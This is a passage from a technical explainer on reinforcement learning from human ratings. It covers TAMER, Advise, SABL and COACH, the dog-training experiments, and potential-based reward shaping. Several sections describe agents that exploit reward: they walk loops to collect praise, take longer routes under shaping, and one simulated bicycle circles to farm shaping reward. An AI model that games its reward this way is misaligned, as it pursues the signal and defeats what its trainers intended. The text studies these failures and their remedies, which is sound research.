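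One loop on this grid goes up the path, one tile to the right, down through the garden and back to the start. A teacher who praises correct moves and punishes wrong ones would praise four of its six moves and punish two. On average, the participants' ratings of the six moves added up to +1.20. Ho and colleagues also calculated how a reward-maximising dog with a γ of 0.99 would behave given each person's ratings, and for 38 of the 39 people it would end up in a loop. The participants seemed to think that dogs care about such rewards, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

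The average response across all 24 moves was −0.03, so these people blamed about as much as they praised. But a loop has a positive total whenever the praise within it outweighs the blame. Knox and Stone's explanation is therefore incomplete, because a trainer whose ratings are perfectly balanced overall can still create these positive circuits.

Ho and colleagues found two main styles of teaching. Fifteen people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another sixteen praised nearly any move onto a path tile, even one away from the house, which would let a dog collect praise by walking back and forth in a loop. The kind of reward made little difference in a follow-up with 80 people. Of the 40 who could use only physical rewards and punishments, 36 created such a loop, as did 35 of the 40 who could use only words.

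Their explanation is that people use reward and punishment to tell the learner which actions are right. A learner that shares this assumption doesn't add the ratings up. It asks which policy the teacher probably has in mind, given the ratings so far:

P(π* | ratings) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Suppose a learner has two possible actions, each equally likely to be the right one, and the teacher praises a right action 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After an action is praised once, the learner is 90% sure that it is right. After a second time, the learner is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, sure. More praise only makes the learner surer of what it already believes, so it gains nothing by going back to collect more. Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping uses "right" and "wrong" labels in much the same way.

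Rating single moves by unfamiliar dogs gives a teacher no chance to notice a loop and correct it, so Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog for eight simulated days. The dog's moves followed a script, though the trainers believed it was responding to them. It improved, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the six-move loop on day eight. The loop still earned an average total of +0.67. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that 24 of the 37 trainers gave the loop a positive total. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop, and the average total was +0.19, which is not significantly different from zero.

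The longer version weakens the case somewhat, because trainers gave less praise as the dog improved, as would a teacher phasing out an incentive. But their praise for the correct moves before the last one still averaged about +0.43 on the day of the loop, when a teacher worried about incentives could have dropped it altogether. Ho and colleagues read both versions as evidence for communication. That seems right for the early part of training, which is also when an agent first has to find the goal.

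Later work on punishment is consistent with this. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Counting only the near future

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor. At γ = 0 the agent takes the action with the best rating, which is what it would do if it treated the ratings as messages about which action is right. A somewhat higher γ may also work, depending on the ratings. In the example at the start of this section, any γ below 0.82 works.

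Designers had already been discounting future ratings more heavily than usual, without discussing it. Knox and Stone found, partly by emailing the researchers, that earlier projects using human ratings had mostly set the discount factor γ between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas learners with a programmed reward rarely go below 0.9. One project had used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a rating one second ahead was 200 steps away and counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its value.

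The drawback of setting γ = 0 is that the agent learns which moves the trainer likes but not what they are for. If someone blocks the usual route, the old ratings still lead it to the same moves, and the trainer has to teach the detour step by step. A far-sighted agent could in principle learn that the goal is valuable and find another way there, perhaps a better one than the trainer knows.

### Sending the agent back to the start

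In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone tried to remove the loop's advantage while keeping the agent far-sighted. In an *episodic* task, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't earn any more praise. Knox and Stone made the maze a *continuing* task, which has no end, by treating arrival at the water as a move back to the start. The robot could then keep earning ratings after it reached the goal.

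In the earlier example, suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step toward the goal, and the robot returns to the start each time it reaches the goal. A robot that keeps reaching the goal then earns +1 on every step. At γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 2.1 for the loop.

In a continuing task, a trainer who adds a constant c to every rating adds the same amount to every policy's return, c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ). The order of the policies stays the same, so a generous trainer does no harm. In an episodic task, the same constant adds more to the return of policies that take longer to finish or never finish.

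Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. The best results came at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 trainers got the robot to the water five times. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did. The differences among discount factors below 1 weren't significant, so the experiment shows that looking far ahead no longer hurt, but not that it helped. At γ = 1, only 12 of 23 trainers succeeded. Without discounting or an end to the task, returns can grow without limit, so the agent can't compare them properly.

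Knox and Stone ran two tests after training, using only the successful robots, and both showed an advantage to looking ahead. First they started each robot from ten different squares off the best route. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten, and robots with lower discount factors did so less often. But the robots with higher discount factors may have visited more of those squares during training, which would also have helped them.

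Then they blocked the best route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1 and none at lower values. This is the clearest evidence that ratings can teach a goal as well as a set of moves. But more than half of the robots at 0.99 failed, and all of them had a map they could use to work out a detour.

VI-TAMER also uses the map to update every square dozens of times per move, which is practical for 30 squares but not for a large task. Most learners mainly update states near the one they are in, so Knox and Stone built a version that planned outward from the robot's current square. With this version, at γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze, the median robot first reached the water after 250 moves, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

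Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again the cause. All values start at 0, and mostly positive ratings raise the values of the squares the robot has already visited. Unvisited squares stay at 0 and look worse, so the robot stays where it has been praised and never gets near the water. Starting every value high would make it explore, but it would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had just discouraged. They suggest starting from an estimate of the average rating instead, but they didn't test this.

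Making the task continuing rather than episodic didn't clearly improve these robots' overall performance. It did help in Mountain Car, where the learner also mainly updated states near the car. At γ = 0.99, the car reached the goal about 153 steps sooner on average than in the episodic version. But performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9.

A continuing task doesn't help with every style of teaching either. Sixteen of Ho and colleagues' participants praised any move along the path. With a trainer like that, an agent can earn +1 on every step by walking back and forth, as much as it would by reaching the goal repeatedly, so it has no reason to prefer the goal. Knox and Stone recommend low discount factors for practical use and leave far-sighted learning in continuing tasks to further research.

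### Subtracting a baseline

A designer could also subtract a fixed baseline from every rating. In the loop example, subtracting 0.25 makes the two moves worth −0.75 and +0.75, so they cancel out, while finishing is still worth 0.75. If the baseline is large enough to make every rating negative, the agent does best by ending the episode as quickly as it can.

Knox and Stone rejected the all-negative version because it is suitable only if every ending is a good one. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in nineteen correct moves or fall into a pit in three wrong ones. The trainer's praise has dropped to +0.4 per correct move, about the level at the end of Ho and colleagues' longer experiment, and each wrong move gets −1. Without discounting, the ratings on the way to the goal total 7.6 and those on the way to the pit total −3. If the designer subtracts 1 from every rating, the totals become −11.4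 and −6, so the robot heads for the pit.

A smaller baseline might avoid this, but the right size depends on how generous the trainer is, and that changes during training. VI-TAMER counts a move without a key press as 0, so subtracting a baseline also turns the trainer's silence into a negative rating. Finally, subtracting a baseline helps only far-sighted agents in episodic tasks, because a constant shift doesn't change which policy is best at γ = 0 or in a continuing task.

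In their last experiment, Knox and Stone set γ to 0.99 and put a pit in the maze, closer to the start than the water was. VI-TAMER robots again did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one. In the episodic version, robots that planned outward from their own square were significantly more likely to reach the water ten times than VI-TAMER robots, even though the VI-TAMER robots were better at maximising the ratings. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planners were less likely to find the loops.

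## Can a rating be read as a verdict on the policy instead?

A learner can read a rating as a verdict on its policy by treating it either as a label that marks an action right or wrong, or as a comparison between the action and what the agent usually does. In their simplest forms, both readings avoid the loops that trap a learner that adds ratings up, because the agent isn't trying to collect praise. But they rest on different assumptions about people, and researchers have tested only some of those assumptions on real trainers.

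### Right with probability C

Advise, an algorithm by Griffith and colleagues, treats ratings as labels. It assumes that the person knows the right answer but that noise sometimes changes the message before it reaches the agent. Each label is correct with probability C, regardless of the state or earlier labels. Labels are always correct at C = 1 and no better than chance at C = 0.5.

Suppose an action has received k "right" labels and m "wrong" ones. If the action is good, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^k (1 − C)^m. If it is bad, the exponents change places. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

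P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = k − m

Only the difference between the two counts matters, so ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones have the same effect as two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones. With C = 0.8 and a difference of Δ = 2, the probability that the action is good is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

Advise works alongside a second learner, which learns from the task reward and assigns its own probability to each action. The agent multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the second learner gives the praised action a probability of 0.3 and the only alternative 0.7. The alternative has no labels, so its probability of being good is still 0.5. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and after rescaling, the agent takes the praised action with probability 0.45.

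Griffith and colleagues' own version gives the labels more influence because it assumes that only one action is right in each state, so praise for one action counts against all the others. The weights in the example become 0.64 for the praised action and 0.04 for the alternative, and the agent takes the praised action with probability 0.87. Assuming a single right action is a strong assumption, since many situations have more than one good action.

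### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A person labelled the best action in every state in advance, and a program then acted as the teacher, so the researchers could control how often it gave a label and how often the label was correct. Advise assumes that each state has only one best action. Where several were equally good, the researchers changed the game by taking 10 points off the reward for all but one.

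Each method's score is on a scale where 0 is the performance of the learner without labels and 1 is the maximum possible. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, compared with 0.58 for the best of three rival methods, and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.16. With labels that were correct only 55% of the time, Advise stayed within a few hundredths of 0, while one rival fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was correct 80% of the time, Advise scored highest in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13 and a rival scored 0.25.

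The competing methods first converted each label into a number, and someone had to choose its size. For reward shaping, 100 worked in Pac-Man, but anything above 1 in Frogger sent the agent into endless loops. Advise is more convenient because only C has to be set. The comparison favored Advise, though, since the researchers gave it the true value of C and kept the other methods at settings they had tuned for perfect labels.

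Nobody knows C when the labels come from real people. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong estimates of C when its true value was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit, as the formula would suggest, since two "right" labels then raise the probability only to 0.60. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in both games. They still warn against overestimating C by much, because a few mistaken labels can then leave the agent stuck on a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

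### Twenty-six human teachers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, then watched recorded games and pressed "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move to give them time to respond. The researchers then gave each person's labels to a learner that played 1,000 games, and used its average score to measure how useful the labels were. They set C to 0.7 for everyone.

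They also built a simulated teacher from one policy that always won. It rated the same recordings, giving positive ratings to moves that matched that policy and negative ratings to the rest.

| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
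| People told that silence would mean "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best. It did worse than the human volunteers because it rated good moves as bad when they belonged to a different winning strategy, while the volunteers accepted several strategies. Here it was the teacher that assumed there was a single right answer. The learner used the first formula above, which allows several actions to be good, so it could benefit from the volunteers' broader approval. A simulated teacher that recognised every winning move might have beaten the volunteers.

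The study by Cederborg and colleagues shows that ordinary people's labels can help this kind of learner. But the volunteers rated recordings of games the experimenters had played themselves, so they never saw an agent respond to their ratings. The experimenters chose this design so that everyone would judge the same moves. As a result, the study can't show whether people's standards shift as an agent improves.

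### What silence means

The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. The learner did better when Cederborg and colleagues counted each silence as "good" than when they counted it as "bad". This was true even for labels from people who had been told that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better.

The findings do not establish that people stay silent when they are satisfied. The researchers also tried labelling every recorded move "good", with no human input, and this worked significantly better than labelling every move "bad". The recorded player was much better than random, so assuming approval for every move was bound to help. The result might have been different with recordings of a beginner.

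People also differ in how they use silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue against assuming that all trainers give feedback the same way. Some praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others correct mistakes and otherwise say nothing. Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), therefore includes one probability that a trainer stays silent after a correct action and another for silence after a wrong one.

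Suppose a trainer says nothing after 80% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, silence raises the probability that it is right from 50% to 80%. Silence from a trainer with the opposite habit lowers it to 20%. If a trainer is silent equally often after correct and wrong actions, silence carries no information about which one occurred.

A second version, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habit during training. If someone keeps saying "wrong" to three of the four possible actions and never comments on the fourth, the fourth is probably right, and that person's silence probably means approval. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), an earlier paper on the two algorithms, reports that both learned faster from people than did methods that treat feedback as numbers. The task was a contextual bandit,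 in which the situation varies but actions don't affect later situations. For tasks with a sequence of actions, the evidence comes from simulated trainers.

### The same step by three different dogs

TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that the rating for an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Trainers in earlier studies had given less feedback as their agents improved, which hinted that the assumption was false, but those trainers might have just been tired.

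They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. The dog made three walks, and the participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two walks, one group saw the dog go straight through the green tiles, another saw it take a mediocre detour around them, and the last saw it take the best route. In the third walk, every group saw the mediocre detour.

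| Behaviour on the first two walks | Change on the third walk | Average rating of the third walk's first step |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | Improved | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | None | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | Got worse | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three groups, so ratings that depended only on the state and the action should have been about the same across groups. Instead, people tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise.

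MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a rating resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average choice. In a state with three actions whose action values are 0, 5 and 10, the middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 once it nearly always takes the best. A trainer who follows this pattern praises the middle action at first and criticises it later.

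Reading ratings as advantages also explains why praise fades. Suppose there are only two actions, worth 10 and 0. When the agent takes the better one half the time, its average is 5 and the better action's advantage is +5. At 90% the advantage is +1, and at 99% it is +0.1. A trainer who rates by advantage therefore gives almost no praise once the agent has mastered the action. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers also learn to reduce praise gradually in behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that studies how rewards and punishments change behaviour.

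The ratings in the experiment only partly fit this account. If it were right, the group whose dog hadn't changed would have given ratings near zero and been less critical than the group whose dog got worse. Instead, the first group's average rating was lower, although the difference wasn't significant. The dog followed a script, so these people had watched it ignore their feedback for two whole walks, and they may have punished it for that. The experiment is good evidence that people rate a mediocre action more highly when it is an improvement, but it doesn't show that their ratings are advantages.

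### From an advantage to an update

If ratings are advantages, an agent can use them to change its policy directly, without predicting them first. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) does this. In an ordinary *actor-critic* learner, one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each went than expected. COACH uses the human trainer's ratings in place of the critic's estimates.

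The policy has adjustable weights θ, which determine the probability π(a|s) of each action. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by those probabilities:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

The agent wants to know which small change in the weights would raise this average fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇. For a single choice, with the action values held fixed, it is

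∇V(s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

The agent can't compute this sum, because it would need the value of every action. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced with π ∇log π:

∇V(s) = Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a)

This expression is now an average over actions, with each counted as often as the agent takes it. The agent can therefore take one action, compute ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a) for it, and move the weights a little in that direction. A single move may be poor, but the moves go in the right direction on average.

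Subtracting V(s) from every action value changes nothing on average. The subtraction contributes V(s) Σ ∇π(a|s), and since the probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to 0. Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, so the agent can use advantages in place of action values. If the trainer's rating f equals the advantage, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

where α is the step size. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, extends the argument to whole sequences of actions, as long as the agent gives each state the right weight according to how often and how early it visits it. MacGlashan and colleagues use it to show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

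Suppose an agent is equally likely to turn left or right, and its policy has one weight for each action. It turns left and receives a rating of +1. With a step size of 0.5, the weight for left rises by 0.25 and the weight for right falls by 0.25, which raises the probability of turning left from 0.50 to 0.62. A second +1 for the same action raises the probability to 0.71, and a third raises it to 0.76. Each increase is smaller than the last because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more probable.

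The proof allows for some bias. A trainer can add the same amount of praise to every action in a state without changing the average policy update, just as subtracting V(s) doesn't change it. But the differences between actions have to be right for the agent's current policy. The trainer can't see that policy's action probabilities and has to guess them from watching the agent.

### Crediting earlier actions

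People respond late and don't rate every action, so COACH also needs a way to apply a rating to the past. It first shifts each rating back by a fixed delay. It then uses an *eligibility trace*, a running total of the gradients for recent actions in which older ones gradually fade:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s)
θ ← θ + α f e

λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the gradients fade. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so with a λ of 0.95, an action from one second earlier kept about 21% of its original weight. With a λ of 0.9999, an action from a minute earlier kept about 83%.

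Long traces can bias learning when ratings are not exact advantages. If ratings are exact advantages, later ones average to zero whatever the earlier action was, so crediting them to that action adds noise but no bias. But if the trainer gives +1 for every correct move, a long trace credits each action with all the praise that follows it. A reward-maximising learner adds up rewards in the same way, with λ as the discount factor, so loops become attractive again.

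Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found another weakness in COACH: it has no discount factor of its own. In their example, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once, so left is better only when the discount factor γ is above 0.6. If a trainer rates each move by its immediate reward, COACH goes left even when the task's γ is below 0.6.

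Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the rating at step t by γ^t and keeps the gradients from earlier steps at full weight. They prove that it converges when ratings are immediate rewards, advantages, or labels of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. The proof for labels assumes that the agent can keep earning 1 at every step forever. It can't do this in a task that ends at the goal, so the loops described earlier could return.

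MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising method, on a small grid. A program supplied the ratings according to three rules.

| Simulated ratings | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task reward only | Learned well | Could fail | Poor without traces, reasonable at λ = 0.9 |
| Praise for each correct move | Fell into loops | Best | Nearly as good |
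| Exact advantages | Poor for most of training | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each method did best with the ratings it was designed for, so the table mostly shows the risk of pairing a method with the wrong kind of ratings. The last row may also be unfair to TAMER, because the update rule MacGlashan and colleagues give for their simplified version adds every rating to a running total, whereas TAMER moves a prediction toward the rating.

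### A robot and a game world

The same researchers then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or backing away from it, each in less than two minutes. For one behaviour, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressing +4. The +4 button used the long trace, so it reinforced the whole approach, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder by itself.

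TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball with a rapid burst of praise, which added up to a large rating. When the trainer later praised it once more for staying, the robot moved off. The single +1 was less than TAMER predicted, so it lowered its prediction for staying until moving forward had the higher predicted rating. In COACH, by contrast, any positive rating makes the action more probable.

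This clearly demonstrates a difference between the methods, but it isn't a measured comparison. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both algorithms worked. The robot also used a variant of the COACH rule that changes the preference for an action directly. This variant was used because it responds faster, but the convergence proof for the basic rule doesn't cover it.

Deep COACH, by Arumugam and colleagues, uses a neural network as the policy and learns from screen images. As in Deep TAMER, the researchers first trained the image-processing layers without ratings and then froze them. Deep COACH also stores experience and learns from it repeatedly, but it stores runs of up to ten actions. Each run ends in a rating, and storing the whole run lets Deep COACH build an eligibility trace for it.

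Reusing old ratings conflicts with the idea that a rating depends on the current policy. Deep COACH corrects for changes in the policy by multiplying each stored gradient by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. This accounts for how often the agent would now take the action, but it doesn't update the rating, which still compares the action with a policy the agent may no longer follow.

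Arumugam and colleagues also had to stop the policy from becoming too certain. In the two-action example above, a rating of −1 lowers an action's probability by only about 0.0001 if that probability is already 0.99. In their experiments, the original COACH sometimes settled on one action, and no amount of feedback could change its behaviour. Deep COACH adds a term that pushes the probabilities toward equality, so that a few ratings are enough to change which action is most probable. The theory calls for random choices, but these would confuse the trainer, so Deep COACH always takes the most probable action.

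In the video game Minecraft, slowed to four actions a second, Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edges of a room. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 ratings. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, but patrolled with frequent stops and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH also had lapses but usually recovered.

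The two trainers gave fewer ratings as the agent improved, which fits the advantage reading. Unlike most trainers in earlier studies, they also gave far more blame than praise at the start of the block task. But both had co-written the paper, so their habits are weak evidence of how other people would rate. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users to later work.

### What researchers have tested on people

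The study with 26 volunteers shows that people's labels are accurate enough to help. It didn't measure C or compare Advise with other ways of using the same labels, so the evidence that Advise outperforms reward shaping comes from simulated teachers. Cederborg and colleagues doubt that errors are independent, since someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. If so, Advise treats repeated labels from the same person as stronger evidence than they are.

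The dog experiment supports the comparison reading by showing that recent behaviour can change the sign of the ratings real people give. COACH's convergence proof relies on exact advantages, which only simulated raters have supplied. The comparisons of COACH with TAMER used simulated raters or the researchers themselves.

### One action under four readings

The readings differ most clearly when praise stops. Suppose a trainer praises a robot three times for turning left at a doorway, then says nothing the next twenty times because the robot has mastered the turn. In the table, the reward learner and TAMER use a step size of 0.1, Advise uses a C of 0.8, and COACH uses the two-action policy described above. The reward learner counts silence as 0, and its discount factor is 0, which rules out loops.

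| Learner | What it keeps for "turn left" | After three praises | After twenty silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | Estimated value | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| TAMER | Predicted rating | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Advise | Probability that the action is good | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| COACH | Probability of taking the action | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The reward learner gradually loses what it learned. It still turns left, but a single stray +1 for turning right would give that action a value of 0.1 and make the robot turn right instead. TAMER, Advise and COACH keep their estimates. TAMER and Advise make no update when there is no rating. COACH multiplies its update by a rating of 0, which is also roughly the advantage of an action the robot already takes nearly every time. I-SABL's estimate might grow stronger with each silence, if it had inferred that this trainer gives no rating when satisfied.

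If the trainer keeps giving praise but makes it fainter, +0.1 each time, TAMER's prediction for turning left sinks toward 0.1. If its prediction for turning right is 0.15, it switches to turning right after twelve of these ratings, even though every one was positive. Advise treats each rating as further evidence that turning left is correct and raises its confidence in that action, and COACH makes turning left slightly more probable.

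A change in the trainer's standards is harder for Advise to handle. If turning left was only an improvement on something worse, and the trainer now wants the robot to go straight on, three "wrong" labels only cancel the three "right" ones and return the probability to 50%. COACH is designed for such changes, but its basic rule also adapts slowly. Three ratings of −1 lower the probability of turning left from 0.76 to 0.58, because each correction is small while the action is still the likely one. Deep COACH would respond faster, but it keeps learning from stored ratings while the trainer is silent, so its policy can change without new ratings.

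## How are ratings combined with a reward the task already provides?

Ratings can guide an ordinary reinforcement learner by changing its reward, its action values or the way it chooses actions. Knox and Stone compared these options and found that their agents did best when the ratings affected only the choice of actions.

The task reward is correct by definition, though it may come only at the end of a game. A trainer could rate every move, but Knox and Stone point out that trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. In their experiments, they therefore let only the task reward determine which behaviour counted as best, and used the ratings to help the agent find it.

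### Four techniques

In 2010, Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining the task reward in Mountain Car with a rating model Ĥ from an earlier TAMER session. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they retested the four most successful and added a second task.

The learner was Sarsa(λ), which they had also compared with TAMER in 2009. In its simplest form, it updates an action value after every step:

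Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. The four techniques add ratings at different points, and a parameter β sets how much the ratings count.

| Technique | Formula | What the ratings affect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The reward in each update |
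| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Action values, both in updates and when choosing |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), only when choosing | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | Take the action with the highest Ĥ with probability min(β, 1), otherwise choose as usual | The choice of action |

Suppose the car estimates a return of −60 for accelerating left and −62 for accelerating right, and the predicted ratings are −0.5 and +1. With β = 2, action biasing adds twice the predicted rating to each estimate, giving −61 for left and −60 for right, so the car goes right. The update to Q then uses only the task's reward of −1, so Q remains an estimate of the task return. Q augmentation leads to the same choice but also uses the sums in its update. With reward shaping, the car still goes left at this point. Moving right would earn a reward of −1 + 2 = +1, but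 this would affect the car's choices only after it had tried the move and updated its values. With control sharing and β = 0.3, the car goes right 30% of the time and otherwise follows its own estimates.

Ĥ contains the trainer's mistakes, which could affect the agent's behavior permanently if Ĥ's influence never faded. Knox and Stone therefore reduced β after every episode for all the techniques except Q augmentation. In 2010 they multiplied it by 0.98 each time, which halves it about every 34 episodes.

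### How extra reward can change the goal

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a two-step route or a five-step route. The task gives a reward of −1 per step, and the trainer gives +1 for every step on either route, since both lead to the goal. With reward shaping and no discounting, the short route is worth 2(β − 1) and the long one 5(β − 1). At β = 0.5 these totals are −1 and −2.5, so the short route is better. At β = 1 both are 0. At β = 2 they are 2 and 5, so the agent should take the long route.

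The trainer meant that each step was a good move, but the formula counts the praise as a reward for taking a step. If β starts at 2 and shrinks by 2% per episode, it falls below 1 after 35 episodes, and the reward favours the short route again. But by then the agent's action values include 35 episodes of praise for the long route, and it may need many more episodes to correct them.

Designers can make this mistake without any human trainer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from August 2026, describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They gave it extra reward for progress toward a destination, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly. According to the survey, this failure motivated a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published the following year.

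### Rewards that cancel out

The theorem concerns extra rewards of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to every state. A potential works somewhat like height on a hill. The agent earns reward by climbing and pays it back by coming down. Adding such a reward, which is called *potential-based shaping*, leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

To see why, add up the extra rewards as the agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

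[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and each later potential cancels likewise. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has a potential of 0, this is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their order stays the same. In a task with no end, the result is the same because γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks toward zero, as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1.

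In the example with two routes, suppose the potential is −2 at the start, −1 halfway along the short route and 0 at the goal. At the four states between the start and the goal on the long route, it is −4, −3, −2 and −1. With no discounting, the short route earns extra rewards of +1 and +1. The long route earns −2 for its first step and +1 for each of the other four. Both add up to 2, so the extra rewards can't raise the long route's total above the short route's, however large β is.

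| β | Short route, raw ratings | Long route, raw ratings | Short route, potential | Long route, potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

The example also shows why raw ratings don't have this form. Without discounting, the rewards from any potential add up to the same total on every route between the same two states, but the trainer's ratings add up to 2 on one route and 5 on the other. To match the potential, the trainer would have had to rate the first step of the long route −2, even though that step leads to the goal.

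The potential of the final state has to be 0, or at least the same whatever the agent did. With γ = 0.9, the short route has a task return of −1.9 and the long route about −4.1. Suppose a designer sets the potential to 0 at the start and −20 at the goal. This adds −20 × 0.9² = −16.2 to the short route but only −20 × 0.9⁵ = −11.8 to the long one, so the long route now has the higher return, −15.9 against −18.1. The survey warns that a program that learns its potential may not meet this condition unless the designer imposes it.

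The theorem shows that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but shaping can still slow learning. A potential that points the wrong way can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time, and the survey cites work in which potential-based shaping substantially harmed performance. Other forms of extra reward may be harmless in a particular environment, but the theorem shows that none is safe in every possible environment.

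One of Knox and Stone's eight techniques turned ratings into a potential by setting Φ(s) to the highest predicted rating of any action in that state. This technique had the least effect of the eight. If a trainer gives +1 to the best action in every state, the potential is 1 everywhere, so without discounting, the differences in potential between states are all 0. Knox and Stone suggest that ratings mostly show which action is better in a given state, not which states are better. They add that trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which did not use information about which states are better.

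### Potentials for actions

*Look-ahead advice*, which Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced in 2003, suits ratings better because its potential φ(s, a) depends on the action as well as the state. The extra reward is γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a). The terms in the sum cancel as before, leaving −φ(s₀, a₀), which now depends on the agent's first action.

In the example with two routes, suppose the potential φ is 4 for the first step of the short route and 0 for the first step of the long one. The learned values are then −2 − 4 = −6 and −5 − 0 = −5, so advice in favour of the short route has made it look worse. Look-ahead advice corrects this by adding φ back when the agent chooses, which restores the true task returns of −2 and −5.

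Q augmentation does almost the same thing. If the augmented values replace Q in the update, the bracket becomes

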